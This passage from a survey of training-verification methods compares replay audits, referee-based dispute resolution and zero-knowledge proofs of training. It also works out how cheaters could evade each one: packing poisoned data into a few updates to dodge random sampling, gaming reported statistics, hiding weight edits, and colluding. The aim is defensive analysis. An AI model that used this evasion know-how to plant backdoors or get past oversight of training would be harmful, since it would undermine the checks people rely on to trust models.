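| Learning rate too high at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 265 s | 135 s | −49% |
| Learning rate too high at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 189 s | 63 s | −67% |
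| Update skipped at 5 steps | 37 | 46 | 265 s | 365 s | +38% |

Xia and colleagues chose these numbers using their knowledge of where the false steps were, which a real auditor would not have. The run was also too short for sampling to be worthwhile. The software replays overlapping stretches separately, so checking all 100 steps meant replaying 395. At that rate, 37 random checks replay about 146 steps, while repeating the entire run once would have replayed only 100 and caught every false step.

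The provider writes the reports, so it can also manipulate the ranking. When the team replaced the values at the false steps with ordinary-looking ones, none of these steps ranked in the top 15 percent. The auditor then needed 92 checks, compared with 74 when checking at random.

False reports can also be caught, because the auditor recomputes the reported values. In a full test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the team planted a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. A random draw selected ten steps, including 35 and 51. The software accepted the first seven and rejected step 35, where the provider had reported an update of zero and the replay gave 0.085. The audit stopped there after about 145 seconds, including the time to load the model, compared with 363 seconds for training. Separate checks of steps 19 and 51 detected the other two faults.

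### Exact replay and replay on other chips

ReplayAudit requires the replay to match the record bit for bit, so a cheater has no error tolerance to exploit. In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 replayed steps matched. But the auditor needs the same type of chip and the same software as the provider, and both must use deterministic settings. For the 7-billion-parameter model, these settings made training 13 to 50 percent slower, depending on the length of the texts. ByteDance measured a difference of less than 0.01 percent on its clusters, so the slowdown varies greatly between systems. Hashing the records and saving checkpoints added less than 1 percent.

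*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets the provider and the auditor use different chips. Before the job starts, the customer runs the declared training briefly on several types of GPU and measures how much the gradients differ. These differences, which arise without any cheating, set the limit on how much difference the audit accepts.

OVIG compares the whole distribution of differences, because a single distance can hide changes to a small part of the model. Suppose an honest replay changes each of a million numbers by 0.001, which gives a total distance of 1. If a cheater changes a thousand of those numbers by 0.016 instead, the distance rises only to about 1.12. Those thousand differences stand out in the distribution because they are 16 times the normal size.

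In tests that reused one limit across different GPUs, datasets and settings, OVIG wrongly rejected at most 1.1 percent of honest results and stopped every attack tested. One attacker knew the limit and stayed within it, but its changes were then too small to produce the intended behaviour. The study did not cover attacks on the optimizer's saved state. In one experiment, the provider kept checkpoints only every 2,000 steps, which reduced storage almost 2,000-fold. The whole system in that experiment needed 14.3 percent more computation than unverified training.

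### Training Witnesses: replay during training

The trainer's own machine can do the replaying. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which a program called the prover runs alongside the training software. At every step, the prover records fingerprints of the batch, and of the weights and the optimizer's state before and after the update. A hash of these records, combined with a secret, then determines whether the prover replays the step, which happens for about 1 percent of steps. The trainer can't limit cheating to the steps that won't be replayed, because steps are selected only after their results are recorded.

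An outside verifier checks the signatures, the links between records, and the outcomes of the random draws, and confirms that the finished model matches the record. The verifier does not repeat any of the training.

To save time, the prover doesn't hash every weight at every step. It multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, narrow matrix and hashes the much smaller result, called a sketch. Take a row with two weights, 2 and 1, and a narrow matrix with one column, (0.6, 0.8). The sketch is

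2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0

Changing either weight alone changes the sketch. To hide a change, a cheater has to adjust both, for instance to 2.4 and 0.7, which also give 2.0. Liu and Sharma prove that with *l* columns, a hidden change must alter at least *l* + 1 weights in the same row.

The prover signs each record, which includes the hash of the previous record. It uses each signing key once and derives the next key from it with a one-way function. Someone who steals the key for step 500 therefore can't use it to recover the key for step 400 and sign a new version of that record.

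Training a model of 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long as normal and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. This overhead is modest, but the scheme depends on trusted software running on a machine that the trainer controls completely. The prover's signing code is scrambled to stop the trainer from extracting its keys or changing what it does, and Liu and Sharma assume that this protection holds. Their mathematical proof relies on a stronger method, a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, but the working system uses scrambled code because it is faster.

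They tested the protection by asking an AI agent, Kimi K3, to produce a false record that would pass, and it failed after eight hours. They call this a minimal exercise and don't claim that the code is fully secure. A trainer that extracted the keys could sign a record of a run that never happened. Users must also trust whoever builds the prover and holds the master key.

### Poison packed into a few updates

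If the prover replays each step with a probability of 1 percent, and a replay always exposes a bad update, the chance of catching at least one of *k* bad updates is

1 − 0.99^*k*

For ten bad updates, this is about 10 percent. It reaches 90 percent only at 230. A trainer who secretly adds the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiments can choose how to distribute them:

| Poisoned documents per update | Bad updates | Chance of detection |
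|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 92% |
| 25 | 10 | 10% |
| 250 | 1 | 1% |

In their experiments, Liu and Sharma spread the altered text evenly over the run, and the prover caught nearly every attack large enough to be effective. A careful attacker would instead concentrate the text in a few steps. A Covenant-72B peer processed about 390,000 tokens per optimizer step, so the 420,000 poisoned tokens would fill little more than one step. The attacker can't be sure that concentrated poison works as well, because the figure of 250 documents comes from tests that scattered them at random. But if there were ten bad updates, the prover would have to replay 21 percent of all steps to have a 90 percent chance of catching at least one.

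The sketch doesn't improve these odds. When a trainer uses undeclared documents, the prover still records a correct sketch of the resulting weights. The next step starts from those weights, so the records are consistent. Only a replay on the declared batch can show that the weights should have been different.

The sketch does prevent anyone from tampering between steps or replacing the finished model with another. However, its mathematical guarantee is weak for small edits. When the prover replays a step, it compares the sketches, the optimizer's state and one randomly chosen weight. Suppose the narrow matrix has 20 columns and a cheater hides a change in 21 of 2 billion weights. The randomly chosen weight is one of those 21 about once in 100 million replays.

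The experimental evidence is more encouraging. Liu and Sharma edited a finished model with 100 million parameters while trying to keep its sketch unchanged. In every result they report, the sketch still differed by more than rounding error would explain. They tried only a few methods, so this doesn't rule out a better one.

The starting weights need a separate check. Liu and Sharma make no security claim about them, so a model that already contains a backdoor could keep it through perfectly recorded fine-tuning.

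### SciCheck: a reference run and a spot-check

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) applies random replay to research, with one scientist training a model and another verifying the work. The trainer first posts a blueprint that fixes the dataset, model type and settings. The verifier then checks the run with a statistical judge and a spot-check.

To build the judge, the verifier trains a reference model under the same blueprint and records statistics of its gradients. The most useful one measures how consistently the numbers in a gradient point the same way:

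*η* = *ḡ*² / (*ḡ*² + *σ*²)

where *ḡ* is their average and *σ* their standard deviation. If a cheater flips the signs of a share *q* of the numbers, the average shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*q*, and *η* falls to (1 − 2*q*)² of its normal value. Flipping 30 percent of the signs reduces *η* to 16 percent, and flipping 10 percent reduces it to 64 percent. The judge rejects a run when *η* falls below 40 percent of the verifier's own value, so it catches the stronger attack but usually misses the weaker one.

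A more serious problem is that the scientist supplies the statistics. In one test, dishonest scientists trained for only part of a run and filled in the rest with slightly altered copies of their earlier statistics. None of the statistical detectors could distinguish these runs from honest ones.

The spot-check reruns ten random segments of 50 steps each, starting from checkpoints the scientist has committed to. If a share *f* of the run is invented, the chance that all ten segments are genuine is at most (1 − *f*)¹⁰. This is 35 percent when a tenth of the run is invented and 3 percent when three tenths are.

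Nguyen and colleagues tested both methods together on three types of small network (100,000 to 500,000 parameters). SciCheck rejected every run with flipped signs or corrupted training data, but it also rejected up to 4.4 percent of honest runs and accepted 31 to 47 percent of runs that were one-tenth invented. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of bad runs caught with the share of rejections that were correct, ranged from 0.906 to 0.976, compared with 0.40 for rejecting every run.

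A verifier who has checkpoints gains little from the judge. The spot-check alone did as well as the full system on two of the networks and slightly better on the third, where the judge rejected honest runs. The judge also accounted for most of the verification time. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mainly because of the reference run, while the spot-check took less than 1.5 seconds.

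If a scientist tampers with a single segment to plant a backdoor, the spot-check has only a 1.5 to 12 percent chance of selecting it. The image classifier's computation wasn't exactly reproducible, so the verifier had to allow errors of up to 84 percent of the distance the weights moved in a segment. One partly invented segment passed with an error of 58 percent because the limit in that case was 65 percent.

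SciCheck saves storage by having the scientist commit to each epoch's checkpoints separately. The verifier then draws segments to check, and the scientist deletes the rest. But if the total number of draws is fixed at ten, a scientist who has seen all ten knows that nobody will check the remaining epochs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest selecting each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that the scientist can't use earlier draws to predict later ones. They didn't build the ledger, and their design doesn't check that the segments form one run ending at the submitted model, so a scientist could submit the record of one run with the model from another.

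### Who keeps the record and who can read it

| System | Who keeps the checkpoints | Who repeats the steps | What others can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReplayAudit | The provider | The customer or its auditor | All reported losses and update sizes, and the weights and data of replayed steps |
| OVIG | The provider, with hashes on a blockchain | A committee with an honest majority | The weights and data of replayed intervals |
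| Training Witnesses | The trainer's machine, briefly | The prover on that machine | The initial and finished weights, the sketches, and hashes of the data |
| SciCheck | The scientist | Another scientist | Statistics for every step, and the weights and data of selected segments |

A customer auditing its own fine-tuning job can safely be shown the data, because it supplied that data, but the provider may object to revealing how it trains. An outside auditor learns something about both the data and the training method. Su and colleagues state that OVIG offers no data privacy during disputes, which makes it unsuitable for hospitals with patient records.

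Training Witnesses reveals the least directly. Its public website receives the record during training and compares the data hashes with those of known text collections. If someone later discovers a poisoned document, a verifier can identify which training records list it.

The same hashes may reveal the training text, though. The prover hashes every window of a fixed number of consecutive tokens. The hash formula uses two constants, which a verifier must know to look up a passage. Multiplying one window's hash by the first constant and subtracting the next window's hash leaves only one token from each window. A computer could find those two tokens by trying the roughly 100,000 possible tokens. Anyone with the complete list of hashes could then probably reconstruct most of the text.

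### From one trainer to many workers

In all these systems, one party controls the whole run. Training Witnesses worked on models split across two GPUs, but one trainer owned both. In a run with many owners, each worker would keep its own signed chain of records. The final hashes would have to go into a shared ledger so that a worker couldn't show different histories to different auditors.

The sampling formula applies here too. Suppose 20 workers send 100,000 updates in total, and auditors replay a random 1 percent of them. If one worker sends ten bad updates, the auditors have about a 10 percent chance of catching it. If ten colluding workers send one bad update each, the chance of catching at least one is the same, but each worker has only a 1 percent chance of being caught. If one is caught and banned, the other nine can remain in the run.

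ReplayAudit seals the record at the end of training, when a customer can still reject the model and withhold payment. In a shared run, that would be too late, because the other workers would already have trained on the damaged weights for thousands of rounds. Workers would need to commit to their updates every round, as Training Witnesses does at every step. The auditors would then either delay the averaging until they finished their checks or be ready to return to an earlier checkpoint.

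SciCheck's judge would need less compute, because statistics from the other workers could replace the reference run. These statistics could also help auditors choose some of the replays. But a cheater could copy the statistics too, so auditors would still have to choose many of the checks at random.

Mixed hardware would require a tolerance like OVIG's. Cooperating workers could then shift their updates in the same direction within that tolerance, and averaging would not cancel the shift. Private data is harder to accommodate. Running a prover on every machine would avoid opening the batches, but each owner could try to break the scrambled code, and one who succeeded could sign false updates.

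A shared run also needs protection against dishonest auditors. Workers who audit each other could approve an accomplice's false update or accuse an honest competitor. ReplayAudit assumes that the provider and auditor do not collude, and SciCheck assumes that the verifier follows the rules. OVIG's committee guards against dishonest auditors as long as most members are honest, but if all five members replay a step, the check takes five times as much computation.

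## Referees and cryptographic proofs for disputed training steps

When two parties disagree about a training run, a referee can settle the dispute by recomputing a tiny part of one step. Optimistic verification uses this approach, accepting a result unless someone challenges it. The challenger repeats the whole run. If the final weights differ, the referee uses both parties' records to find a step on which they disagree and checks only that step.

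Repeating the whole training run catches errors that replaying randomly chosen steps usually misses, because even one bad update in 100,000 changes the final weights. But it at least doubles the computation.

### Finding one step in 1,024

Suppose a trainer and a challenger each run 1,024 steps from the same starting weights and hash the training state after every step. Their hashes for checkpoint 1,024 differ. The referee asks both for the hash of checkpoint 512. If these match, the parties diverged in the second half, and if not, in the first. Each further question halves the range. If the trainer cheated at step 700, the search goes like this:

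| Question | Checkpoint | Hashes | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | match | 512–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | differ | 512–768 |
| 3 | 640 | match | 640–768 |
| 4 | 704 | differ | 640–704 |
| 5 | 672 | match | 672–704 |
| 6 | 688 | match | 688–704 |
| 7 | 696 | match | 696–704 |
| 8 | 700 | differ | 696–700 |
| 9 | 698 | match | 698–700 |
| 10 | 699 | match | 699–700 |

The referee needed only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, to find that the parties agree on the state before step 700 but disagree on the state after it. Both parties committed to the Merkle root of all their hashes before the search, so neither can change a hash after seeing which one the referee requests. In Srivastava, Arora and Boneh's version, described in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, a trainer who refuses to answer in time fails the audit.

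The same search works inside the step, which is a long series of operations such as matrix multiplications. If there are 4,096 of them, the referee needs 12 more questions to find one operation for which both parties have the same inputs but different outputs. The referee then recomputes that operation, which is one of about 4.2 million in the run.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted this method to neural networks at Gensyn, a company that builds a market for computing power. Hashing the full state of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 15 seconds, so Verde's trainers don't do it at every step. In the example, they could save 32 checkpoints, 32 steps apart, and send the referee all 32 hashes at once. The first mismatch narrows the dispute to steps 673 to 704. Both parties rerun those 32 steps, hash each one, and find step 700 in the second comparison. With *N*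 checkpoints at each level, the share of the run that each party has to repeat is

1/*N* + 1/*N*² + 1/*N*³ + …

This is under 6 percent for *N* = 20 and under 1.1 percent for *N* = 100. Saving 100 checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter model takes a few terabytes, and saving 20 takes a few hundred gigabytes.

Within the step, Verde's referee often doesn't need to compute anything. If the parties ran different operations, the agreed description of the model shows who was wrong. If they used different inputs, a Merkle proof shows which input came from the agreed checkpoint or dataset, so a trainer who swapped a document would lose the dispute. The referee recomputes an operation only if the inputs match but the outputs differ. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. A program on a blockchain could in principle act as the referee,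 but Ethereum, the best-known platform for such programs, has no built-in support for the fractional numbers used in training.

### Honest chips that disagree

The search requires honest parties to get identical hashes, and on different chips they usually don't. Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, and GPU models with different numbers and sizes of processing units divide the sum differently. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same network on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings, and got three different models. A referee comparing the hashes of two such runs would find a dispute almost immediately, even though nobody had cheated.

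Their remedy is to record how the trainer rounds. Both parties compute in 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most of the tiny differences. Differences remain when values are close to a rounding boundary. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, the trainer's 2.4999 becomes 2 but the auditor's 2.5001 becomes 3. The trainer therefore records that it rounded down, and the auditor does the same. The trainer records a direction only near a boundary, because copying it elsewhere could cause an error. If the trainer rounds 2.0001 down to 2 and the auditor has 1.9999, rounding down would give the auditor 1.

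This made the weights identical for every pairing of the three GPU types. The team tested it on ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and on fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The records for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step. Of the 92 million values recorded per step, the auditor needed only about 21, but the trainer can't tell in advance which ones.

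A dishonest trainer could choose the rounding directions to influence the final model. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this choice gives the trainer too little freedom to implant a chosen backdoor, because the trainer must still use the agreed data and settings. They leave a full analysis to future work.

Verde instead fixes the order of the additions. Each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum, so a GPU can still compute many entries at once, as long as it adds the terms within each entry in the agreed order. This needs no rounding records, and honest trainers' results match exactly on any chip that follows the same arithmetic standard. Fixing the order made training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model take 67 percent longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374 percent longer on the smaller T4. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model took 126 percent longer. With two trainers,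 the 1-billion-parameter run on A100s would need about 3.3 times as much computation as a single ordinary run. The software supported only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per trainer, while large runs mostly use 16-bit numbers and many GPUs.

OVIG, the system from Su and colleagues that random auditors can use on mixed hardware, accepts small differences in results instead of removing them. The team measured the differences that arise in honest training on nine types of NVIDIA GPU and one type of AMD GPU, using two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. Limits based on the first 100 steps wrongly rejected at most 0.43 percent of the next 3,000 honest steps. In practice, the team triples the limits to allow for new settings.

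A wider limit lets an attacker make larger changes, so the team tested an attacker who changed the training gradients as much as the limit allowed. Without a check, the attack changed 86 percent of the targeted predictions of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. Under OVIG, it changed none, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. With the same number of steps but a limit on the plain distance between weights, as in Proof-of-Learning, the attack succeeded every time. Most of these tests trained only about 25 million of the model's parameters.

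| | Recorded rounding | Fixed order (Verde) | Tolerance (OVIG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest language model tested | 117 million parameters | 8 billion, fine-tuning only | 4 billion, fine-tuning only |
| Reported overhead | 20–40% for the trainer, 30–70% for the auditor | 67–374% for training the 1-billion-parameter model | 14.3% for the whole system |
| Honest results rejected | None in tests | None on compatible chips | At most 1.1% |

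OVIG's overhead is low partly because its committee replays only 5 percent of the run, while a challenger in the other two systems repeats all of it. OVIG also can't use the search by hashes, because a hash doesn't show whether two results are close. Its committee has to download the provider's saved weights, repeat the training between them, and compare the gradients computed from its own result with those computed from the provider's. None of the three projects tested a run shared by many workers. For such a run, the parties would also have to fix the order in which All-Reduce adds the workers' updates, or set a tolerance for the differences caused by changes in that order.

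### Paying for an honest challenger

Verde guarantees the right result if at least one trainer is honest. If all of them submit the same false result, there is no dispute, and the client accepts it. Suppose a fifth of the available trainers are dishonest and work together. If the client picks two at random, the chance that both are dishonest is about 4 percent. With three, the chance that all are dishonest is 0.8 percent, but each additional trainer has to repeat the complete run. Arun and colleagues warn that trainers who rent machines from the same data centre could also suffer the same fault.

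Someone has to pay the challenger even if there is no cheating. Suppose a challenge costs $100,000 and one trainer in 50 cheats. A challenger who is paid only for exposing a cheat would need a reward of at least $5 million to break even. If the reward comes out of the cheat's deposit, the risk of losing it may deter all but one trainer in 500, and the reward would then have to be $50 million. A project that relies on challengers therefore has to pay for their work directly, as Verde's client does by hiring two trainers from the start.

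OVIG avoids much of this expense by checking only part of the run. The provider pays a deposit, which it loses if a check fails, and a fee covers the committee's costs. In Su and colleagues' example, checking 5 percent of the run required a deposit of about $493, and checking 1 percent required about $2,436. Like other financial penalties, the risk of losing the deposit deters only providers who want to make money.

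Even with good incentives, it is unclear which design is best for training. The field survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists this as an open research question.

### Proofs that reveal neither data nor weights

Challengers and referees need to see at least some of the data and weights, which a hospital or an AI company may refuse to share. A zero-knowledge proof of training avoids this. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) define it in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* as a proof that someone correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset, without revealing anything else about either. The proof needs no challenger, because a false result would fail the check.

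Such a proof can be much easier to check than the computation was to perform. A simplified version resembles the checksums that ByteDance uses to find faulty chips. If *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), then the first row of *AB* is (19, 22). A cheater who claims (20, 21) passes a checksum based on row sums, since both rows add up to 41. The verifier can expose the cheater by picking random weights, say 3 and 5, after the cheater has committed to an answer. The true row gives 19 × 3 + 22 × 5 = 167, and the false one gives 165. The verifier can get 167 without computing *AB*. Multiplying *B* by the weights gives 45 and 61, and multiplying the first row of *A* by those numbers gives 1 × 45 + 2 × 61 = 167. Real proof systems perform checks like this on hidden numbers and combine millions of these checks into one short proof.

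Like replay, such a proof doesn't detect poison in the committed data. The training procedure itself usually has to be public, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out, although companies often treat it as a trade secret.

### What proofs of training cost

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose the most ambitious plan so far, a way to verify the training of models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They estimate that a usable prototype would take about 36 months to build. Nobody has yet tested the complete system.

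Before training, the developer would commit to the model's design, its data and its initial weights. During training, the cluster would hash selected intermediate results, and devices installed by the auditor would hash the messages between machines. Without these independent hashes, a developer could commit to a consistent record of a run that never took place. The auditor would then pick steps at random, and the developer would repeat each one and produce a zero-knowledge proof that the repeated step matches the recorded hashes. Like other random checks, this method could easily miss an attack confined to a few steps.

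Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues project that this design would add 2 to 10 percent overhead to training a model the size of Llama 3 405B. The largest part comes from making the computation deterministic, which they put at 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. The projection excludes the overhead of producing the proofs. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, so it wouldn't apply to most of the shared runs that need it.

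The working systems are much more limited:

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen (2024) | Complete training steps | 10 million parameters | 22 minutes per step, measured |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | One step of fine-tuning | 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds per step, measured |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | One evaluation of a trained model | About 100 times larger than earlier systems | 41–59 seconds, measured |
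| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) | Randomly chosen steps of a full run | 100 billion to 1 trillion parameters | 2–10% of training, projected, without the proofs |

Kaizen, a system by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, updates a single proof after every training step, so the proof stays at 1.36 megabytes and takes about a tenth of a second to check, however long the run is. But each step takes 22 minutes, so 1,024 steps would take more than two weeks. For the same image classifier, Srivastava and colleagues needed six seconds per step for training and auditing together.

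VeriLoRA can handle models with up to 13 billion parameters because it proves LoRA training, which takes less compute than full training by keeping the original weights fixed and training small added matrices. Based on the times Xia and colleagues cite, proving a 200-step job would take 7 to 14 hours.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a faster system that proves something weaker. It certifies the outcome of training with one forward pass through the model, so the computation needed doesn't depend on the number of training steps. Because it checks only the outcome, it can't show whether a particular step was false. The reported timings come from artificial inputs.

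Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a large training run was computed correctly would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself, using existing methods. At that rate, proving one second of training would take almost six days on the same hardware. Existing systems also convert the numbers to a format with exact arithmetic, so the computation they prove differs slightly from the one a GPU normally performs.

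Faster hardware would help, since producing a proof is the bottleneck and checking one already takes little computation. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), memory is the first limit on the size of the computation a machine can prove. For now, other methods are more practical. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* would have auditors recompute samples on isolated machines, with zero-knowledge proofs as a backup if they mature.

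### Which steps of a shared run have proofs

A shared run needs evidence about the server as well as the workers. *SoK* (Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) examines this for federated learning, in which each participant trains on private data and a central server combines the updates. The paper treats the run as an append-only transcript that begins with the agreed rules and the initial model. Each round adds the updates the server received, the ones it admitted, the combined result and the new checkpoint.

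Rizzini and colleagues list seven claims about this transcript that someone would have to prove. They reviewed 13 systems, seven based on zero-knowledge proofs and six on protected hardware, and counted how many addressed each claim. The last column gives the extra time per round in one of the hardware-based systems, VerifiableFL, for four participants training GPT-2:

| Claim | Systems, out of 13 | Extra time |
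|---|---|---|
| The participant used the dataset it registered | 2 | 0.6 s |
| It computed the update by the agreed procedure | 6 | 866 s |
| The update is within agreed limits, for instance on size | 5 | 117 s |
| The evidence isn't copied from an earlier round | 1 | 0.7 s |
| The server admitted exactly the updates that passed the checks | 2 | 1.5 s |
| It combined them correctly | 10 | 5 s |
| It shows everyone the same result | 3 | 2.9 s |

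Researchers have focused on proving that the server combines the updates correctly, and have neglected several other claims that would take little computation to prove. One is that the server applied the admission rule correctly. In Covenant-72B, a validator could keep rejecting an honest peer without leaving evidence in the accepted updates. Proof of this claim would expose such rejections, provided the rule is precise enough to check. VerifiableFL addresses most of the claims, but it needs a kind of protected hardware that nobody sells yet.

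Proving that a participant trained correctly remains the hardest part. Zero-knowledge systems that prove the training itself handle only very small models. Others prove something easier, such as that the update isn't too large or that the resulting model is accurate enough. If worker D sends −7 instead of +1, a size limit can exclude the update, but 0.8 would pass, and only a proof of the training would reveal the change. Even then, all seven claims can be true if D trains correctly on registered but poisoned data.

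Even the easier proofs take time. Proving that an update was within its limits took 76 seconds for ResNet-20, which has only about 270,000 weights. For the larger ResNet-50 with 32 participants, a server needed 55 minutes per round to prove that it had combined the updates correctly, and checking the proof took 27 minutes. In an open run like Covenant-72B, everyone can download the updates, so repeating the averaging is a much simpler way to check it. A proof is worth the computing time mainly when the updates have to stay private.

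*Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method for federated learning that lets participants create a proof of the training that anyone can check. But a proof of correct computation doesn't show how many independent people took part. Rizzini and colleagues found that none of the 13 systems fully prevents one attacker from joining under many names, and that full prevention requires something outside the proofs, such as verified identities or a deposit from every participant.
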